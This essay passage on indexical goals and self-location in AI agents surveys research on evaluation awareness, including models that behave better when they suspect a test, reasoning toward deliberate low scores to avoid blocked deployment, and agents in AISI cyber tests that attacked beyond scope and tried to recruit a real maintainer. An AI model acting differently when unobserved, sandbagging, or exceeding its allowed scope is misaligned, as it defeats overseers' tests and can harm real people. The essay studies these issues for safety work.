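On the first reading, Ana's safety strangely depends on how many tests the company runs. With n tests, the total is n − 50, so the agent does the check if the company runs 49 tests and skips it if the company runs 51, although the extra tests change nothing in her house. This resembles the "brain race" between Dr. Evil and the Defense Force, except that nobody has to intend it.

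The second reading protects Ana, but taken literally it excludes every human being if our own world is a simulation, because then nobody in it is outside every simulation. An agent convinced by Bostrom's argument would then have little reason to do the check. A developer could avoid this by having "people" refer to the population whose members wrote the training text. That population consists of human beings whether or not our world is simulated, and it doesn't include a simulated Ana in a company's test.

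Both this version and the second reading can make tests less informative. An agent that is certain it is in a test, and that the people there are simulated, has no reason to treat them well, so how it treats them is poor evidence of how it will treat Ana. The problem depends on how well agents can recognize tests, because an agent that cannot rule out being deployed does the check in all 100 cases.

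### How often do models notice tests?

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examine both the ability of models to distinguish tests from deployment and their propensity to do so, since a model might be able to tell the two apart but seldom do so. Needham and colleagues (2025) studied ability earlier. Most of the models in their study overestimated how accurate they were, and newer ones were no better in this respect, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

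Many measurements of propensity use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Another model reads this reasoning and flags remarks about being in a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share of samples with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests.

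More recent rates are higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulated deployment based on 54,218 past tasks from staff use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Researchers kept each earlier conversation, had GPT-6 Astra write the next turn, and used another language model to imitate tool responses. A judge model asked to pick the real continuation chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, so the imitation was fairly good. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, separately tested GPT-6 Astra in six environments built to reveal deception or sabotage.

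| Setting | Model | Reasoning that showed evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original Codex traffic | several | 0.76% |
| Simulated Codex deployment | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated Codex deployment | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

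The first row shows that models sometimes suspect a test during real work. Several models produced that traffic, so the row doesn't give a false alarm rate for GPT-6 Astra.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports as a main finding that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that later versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. That may be right, but a comparison between two models is weak evidence for "always".

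Awareness of being tested also influences how some models behave. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes an experiment in which covert misbehavior increased after remarks about testing were removed from a model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal features that represent test situations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so its good behavior depended only partly on recognizing tests.

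Results from a simulated deployment of GPT-6 Astra suggest the same. Astra produced 53% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. But this would not exclude cases in which a model recognized a test without mentioning it, which the Claude experiment suggests can happen.

### Recognition or uncertainty about location?

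None of these rates shows by itself that a model is unsure which center is its own. A model could learn that certain odd details tend to go with certain grading, and react to those details without any view about where it is. Evaluation awareness fell across ten models when Anthropic made the scenarios in Petri, its automated testing tool, more realistic. Mere recognition of test-like text would explain this drop, but so would good reasoning about location, since realistic inputs are also more likely in deployment.

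Other results are evidence against a model having a settled belief about where it is. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found reasoning that switched between "the evaluation" and "the training environment" as if they were the same. In one of their setups, researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation. A high score would block its deployment in one version, and a low score would in the other. Reasoning about being in an evaluation became more common over training only when a high score would block deployment, which gave the model a reason to score badly on purpose. A belief about where one is should not depend so much on what one stands to gain. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found models reasoning about grading or monitoring in real use, in about 0.01% of a sample of Codex conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT turns. The model did not show awareness that it was in deployment in any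 of the confirmed cases.

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra come closer to centered uncertainty. AISI gave the model hard cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, while other language models simulated everything it could reach. In its reasoning, the model often considered that its environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. It carried out attacks beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. OpenAI says it is unclear how much thoughts about simulation influenced these actions. If the model attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be simulated, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

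An agent can also correctly believe that it is in a test but be wrong about who its actions affect. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, and some of the agents reached the live internet. Willison quotes AISI's technical report, which lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action there. In the most serious one, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to help with its attack. AISI is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people. The 99-to-1 example assumed that everyone in a test is simulated, which was false in these runs.

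The clearest sign that telling a model where it is can change its behavior comes from a small experiment in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) added one sentence to the start of a task that tempts models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added sentence is self-locating because "this environment" refers to wherever the model is. But it also reveals what the benchmark measures, so the model may have responded to that. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

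So models recognize many tests, and some behave differently when they do. The evidence does not yet show that they divide their credence among centers and weigh the outcomes at each. Researchers could test for this by changing only one number in a task's text, telling the model either that 99 of every 100 runs with this text are tests or that only one is. A model that merely reacts to test-like text should behave about the same in both cases. With the payoffs from the boiler example, a model that is uncertain about its location and cares about whoever is around it should skip the check in the first case and do it in the second. A model that cares only about people outside the simulation should do the check in both. Its actions would look like those of a model that ignores the number, so researchers would also have to ask the model how likely it is to be in a test.

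## Can a goal be written without indexicals?

In an agent's goal, "people" can implicitly mean "people around here". A developer can remove that indexical by defining "people" as the population that wrote the training text. If developers could also replace "my", "me" and "now", a goal would specify the same outcome whichever instance had it, and copying or testing the agent would not change what the goal refers to.

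A developer can try to write a goal without indexicals in at least three ways: by replacing "I" with a description, by having all copies follow a single policy, or by defining the goal in terms of which computations run anywhere in the world. Each is meant to turn a centered goal, U(w, i, t), into an impersonal one, U(w). Whether the agent can also do without "I" in its beliefs is a separate question, because it still has to act on the goal from a particular place in the world.

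### Ten bits for one instance

Suppose the heating company runs 1,024 otherwise identical instances, and a developer wants to single out Ana's without using "my". If the company has numbered them from 0 to 1,023, the developer can single it out by its number, which takes 10 bits. Each bit halves the remaining candidates, so ten bits leave only one. In general, singling out one of n candidates takes log₂ n bits, so doubling the number of instances adds only one bit.

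An instance's number takes only ten bits, but the developer has to give each instance its own number separately, which takes 10,240 bits in total. If training instead put "warm the house of instance 389's operator" into the shared weights, the other 1,023 instances would also have the goal of warming a house whose boiler they don't control. "My operator" can stay in the shared weights because it refers to the operator of whichever instance uses it.

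A description can also stop fitting, as "the bearded philosopher" did after Perry shaved. If the goal identifies Ana's instance by its server and the company moves that instance to another server, the goal will refer to whichever instance runs on the old server next.

One advantage of a goal written without indexicals is that other agents can share it. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* points out that an agent can consistently care about one particular individual without being that individual. Ana's instance could pass a goal about "instance 389's operator" to a helper, and the goal would still be about Ana.

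### What if nobody has numbered the instances?

The number 389 is useful only with the company's list. Without a list, the description has to start from the world as a whole. UDASSA, a theory named for the "universal distribution" and the "absolute self-selection assumption", gives a way to measure how long that description would be. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the theory on a mailing list and later gave it up in favor of updateless decision theory, which replaces "I" in a different way.

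Finney (2005) described the theory in a mailing-list post, *UD + ASSA*, and more fully in *Summary of UDASSA*. The measure of a piece of information is the probability that a universal computer outputs it when running a random program. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, as in AIXI, so information that a short program can output has a high measure. Finney suspects that observers like us get most of their measure from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer in it. Such a program is close to a centered world written as code.

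The self-selection assumption then implies that you are more likely to be something with a high measure. Finney admits that this seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3, and restricts the comparison to things about as complex as we are.

If the second part of the program takes 10 bits for each of the 1,024 instances, they all get the same measure, and the theory matches Elga's principle of equal credence. The two differ when some locations take fewer bits to describe. Suppose copy A runs on the first server in a building and copy B on one somewhere in the middle, so that A's address is 4 bits shorter. A's location then has 2⁴ = 16 times the measure of B's, and a copy that doesn't know its label should be 16/17, or about 94%, confident that it is A.

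This can change what the copy does. When the operator made an offer in which A would gain 1 unit and B would lose 10, a copy that didn't know its label accepted only if its probability of being A was above 10/11, or about 91%. The copy accepts if A's address is 4 bits shorter than B's, but refuses if it is only 3 bits shorter, because its probability of being A is then 8/9, or about 89%.

One bit of address length seems too small a difference to decide this. Which addresses are short also depends on the choice of universal computer. Finney notes that the distributions for any two such computers agree up to a constant factor, but here a factor of two is enough to reverse the decision. The measure is also uncomputable, though Finney thinks an approximation is good enough.

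One advantage of unequal weights is that infinitely many of them can all be above 0 and still add up to 1, as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on do. Morgan, with infinitely many duplicates, had to give every serial number a probability of 0.

So far the measure has been a probability in the agent's beliefs. A developer could instead use it to set how much each location matters in the agent's goal. This goal would contain no "I", but it would cover everybody and give more weight to those who are easy to find, so it could not replace a goal about Ana. Exact copies add to the measure of whatever they copy, so the goal could also give the agent a reason to make more copies.

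### Finding a file in the universe

QACI, a proposal by Tamsin Leake, describes a file instead of an agent. The name stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval", as *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* explains. Somebody receives a question in one computer file and later saves an answer in another. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question, such as "return a good scoring of actions". The goal refers to whoever would have responded to that file, so a developer doesn't have to write "do what my developers want".

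To make this work, the goal has to specify where the file is. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, define this mathematically. In outline, the definition goes through these steps:

1. Consider all the universes a computer could simulate, and give each a weight.
2. In each universe, look for pairs of programs in which one splits the state of the world into the question file and everything else, and the other puts them back together.
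3. Give more weight to pairs that are simple and run quickly.
4. Use the second program to put a different question in the file's place, and look for the answer in the future of that altered world.

The answer is a piece of mathematics that scores the AI's possible actions, and the AI chooses one it expects to score well. It has to guess, because nobody could search all those universes.

The file must be much longer than 10 bits. Ten bits can single out one instance on a list of 1,024, but a random 10-bit string would match a 10-bit file about once in every 1,024 tries, and a universe contains a great many strings. The file's pattern of ones and zeros is the same whoever reads it, so it meets Chalmers' requirement that a description used to locate someone must not depend on the reader's surroundings.

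But a file can have copies, and somebody could create fake ones to take control of the goal. To exclude later forgeries, Leake and Persson select the matches in a universe that are closest in time. They also require the answer to carry a signature computed from the question. It is uncertain whether this is enough. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, predicts that a method that extracts the file from one world will return "garbage" in the vast majority of others, and expresses the hope that the successes will outweigh the noise.

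The definition also uses two large files of observations, one from before the question and one from between the question and the AI's launch. They are meant to help the AI "locate itself in the multiverse of all possible computations". So even a goal written entirely in mathematics comes with information about where the agent is.

### One choice for every copy

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposes an agent that doesn't have to ask which copy it is. The agent is a program, S, and its memories and sensory data form an input, X. It treats the world as a larger program that runs S, possibly in several places. To make a decision, the agent

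1. finds every place where the world runs S on input X,
2. works out, for each possible output, what would happen if S returned that output in all of those places, and
3. returns the output with the best consequences.

For a language model, S would roughly be the weights plus the software that runs them, and X would be the text in its context. Wei Dai's proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The post *another attempt to explain UDT* sums up the idea as "You're all your copies at once."

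Suppose that copies A and B each get the message "You gain 1 unit and the other copy loses 10", and that their goal is to maximize the total in both accounts. They run the same program on the same input, so there is one decision to make:

| Policy | A's account | B's account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 − 10 = −9 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −18 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

UDT rejects the policy of accepting. If the messages also tell the copies their labels, a policy needs a response to each of the two inputs. Accepting on only one label loses 9 in total, which is still worse than refusing on both. So learning "I am A" no longer puts a copy in conflict with its original.

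The theory is "updateless" because the agent doesn't use its input to rule out worlds. The agent can still learn, as Wei Dai shows with an example. Before each draw from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls, an agent has to predict how likely the next ball is to be red. Its input is the list of balls drawn so far. When that list is "red", the output that scores best on average, over all possible orders of the balls, is 4/9, which is the same answer an agent would get by updating.

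UDT is simplest to apply when the copies run exactly the same program. Armstrong (2011) proposes anthropic decision theory, which extends to agents that are not identical. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's own place in the world, not to the company.) The theory relies on "self-confirming linkings", Armstrong's term for beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that become true if the agents hold them. Suppose A and B have learned different things since the copying, but each believes that the other will choose as it does. Each then expects −9 for both if it accepts and 0 for both if it refuses, so both refuse and the belief is true. Armstrong claims that agents who follow the theory can achieve gains that others miss. But if only one copy holds such a belief, it refuses and loses 10 when the other accepts.

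In this symmetrical case even selfish copies would refuse, because −9 is bad for each of them. But if only A gets an offer, B has no decision that A's could be linked to, so a selfish A accepts, against the original's wishes.

UDT avoids this conflict only because it doesn't allow such a goal. Its utility function applies to complete histories of the world, and in a history with two accounts, "my account" doesn't pick out either one. The developer has to write "A's account", "B's account" or "both accounts", and every copy then has that goal permanently. With "A's account", B would work for A's benefit. UDT therefore specifies how copies can pursue an impersonal goal together, but somebody must first translate the original goal into that form. Wei Dai calls translating preferences faithfully a major open problem.

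An updateless agent also has to make sacrifices that may seem strange from its own position. In counterfactual mugging, it pays the $100 after losing the coin toss, when it knows it will not receive the prize. Paying is reasonable if the agent's goal covers both outcomes of the toss, but not if the goal is about what happens to *it* from now on.

### Caring about which computations run

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, removes the agent's viewpoint from its hypotheses as well as its goal. A hypothesis in this theory describes a physical world together with mathematical facts about what programs output. It doesn't mark any data as the agent's own, whereas AIXI's hypotheses have to pick out the data that AIXI receives.

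A rule called the bridge transform then determines which computations the world is running. Roughly, these are the ones whose results affect the physical world. If a different result from a certain program would have kept Ana's boiler off, the world is running that program. The agent's program is one of many that a world may run, so the agent can replace "I received this input" with "the world runs this program on this input".

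One way to write a goal without indexicals is to assign values to which computations run and what their results are. A goal about "my experiences" then becomes a goal about the results of a certain program wherever it runs. Copies A and B run the same program, so they count equally. An agent with this goal therefore refuses to take 10 from one copy to give 1 to the other.

The "infra-Bayesian" part is about uncertainty. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, gives the example of a sequence of bits in which the agent understands only the even-numbered ones. An ordinary Bayesian might treat each odd-numbered bit as a fair coin toss, and would be wrong if two-thirds of them were zeros. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead use a set of probability distributions for those bits. If the real environment is in the set, the agent is guaranteed a minimum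 expected utility.

This approach would also help with a case that Weatherson's ranges of probability left unsettled. A copy whose probability of being A could be anything from 0 to 1 has an expected gain between −10 and +1 if it accepts the offer to A. Accepting therefore guarantees only −10, while refusing guarantees 0, so an agent that maximizes the guaranteed amount refuses.

Kosoy's theory makes strong assumptions. The agent has to know its own source code, and the goal can assign value only to computations. The temperature of a house is not a computation, so a developer would have to replace it with something like the computation that takes place in Ana's brain when she is warm. If a list of computations doesn't settle the truths about experience in Q, the goal could leave out what Ana cares about.

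The theory also requires that running an additional computation never make the outcome worse, other things being equal. Suppose a test includes a detailed simulation of somebody freezing in an unheated house. The agent could prefer a simulation in which that person is warm, but it could not prefer that the simulation had never run. Many people would say that some lives are so bad that it would be better if they had never existed, and a goal of this kind cannot express that.

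### Which outputs are the agent's own?

Suppose one of these methods gives Ana's instance a goal without "I", such as "Ana's house is warm at every hour". Perry's shopper stopped only when he thought "I am making a mess", so what will make the instance turn on the boiler?

Ninan describes a pattern that explanations of action may always follow:

- If I do this, p will happen.
- I want p to happen.
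- So I should do this.

Here the goal p can be entirely impersonal. Al and Betty both wanted the bear to leave, but only Al could think "If *I* roll up in a ball, it will leave." Ninan finds it plausible, but does not argue, that every explanation of an action includes a belief of this kind. If so, removing "I" from p does not remove it from the belief that connects the action with p.

Using a description in the goal doesn't fill this gap, because the developer has only moved the indexical from the goal to a belief. "If instance 389 turns on its boiler, Ana's house will be warm" gives an instance no reason to do anything until it believes "I am instance 389."

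UDT and Kosoy's theory seem to do better, because they can replace the first line with "If program S returns this output, p will happen." The agent works out the best output for S and returns it. But suppose an engineer mistakenly gives the agent the source code of another program, S*, as its own. The agent correctly works out the best output for S*, which runs in another house, and then returns that output in Ana's house. So its success depends on the truth of "I am the process running S".

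That sentence is an indexical truth by the test used for the two gods, because in the same world it is true for A and B but false for an instance of another model. So even a complete description of S doesn't entail it.

Still, an agent can act in accordance with a truth without representing it. A thermostat needs no belief about which boiler is its own, because an electrician has connected it to the right one. An engineer can likewise ensure that the program S an agent reasons about is the one whose outputs reach the boiler. The design then makes "I am the process running S" true, and the agent can rely on this indexical truth without having to discover it.

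The drawback is that the agent can't notice when its description of itself stops being true. Suppose the company retrains the model but leaves the old source code in place as the agent's self-description. The agent will go on choosing outputs for a program that no longer runs. To detect this, it would have to check whether the program it reasons about is still the one that *it* is running, which brings "I" back into its beliefs. Some agents couldn't even make this check. Another commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* points out that AIXI considers only computable models of the world but is itself uncomputable, so it can't find itself in any of them.

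Building in "I am running S" also doesn't let an agent tell which of two instances of S it is. Suppose the Dublin instance should finish its job and the Singapore instance should stop. They run the same program, so if their inputs are identical, they get the same instructions. If the program always returns "finish" or always returns "stop", one instance does the wrong thing. Each instance could instead choose at random, independently, finishing with probability p. Whatever the goal, the chance that Dublin finishes and Singapore stops is then p(1 − p), which is at most ¼, when p is ½.

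Giving each instance a different input solves the problem. If only one instance receives the message "Dublin", the policy "finish on 'Dublin', otherwise stop" works every time. The agent doesn't have to form the thought "I am in Dublin", because the policy maps the input directly to an action. But the input can replace that thought only because it reaches just one instance.

The indexical thought is harder to leave out once an agent stores information from several sources. Partridge, Mitchell and Cola (2025), in *Digitalizing Uncertain Information*, face this problem when designing databases for intelligence services. One agency may believe that a woman called Anne could have been in Edinburgh on a certain Saturday, while another believes she could have been in Brighton. An agency's system should record both views, but it must also mark which one is the agency's own. Otherwise it can't determine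 which one to update when new information arrives.

The heating instances would need the same kind of mark if they kept their notes in one shared file. From the entries "instance 389's operator wants 21 degrees" and "instance 390's operator wants 17 degrees", Ana's instance can tell what each customer wants. But to set the boiler, it also has to treat "389" as its own number, the way Millikan's creature treats "JP" as its own name.
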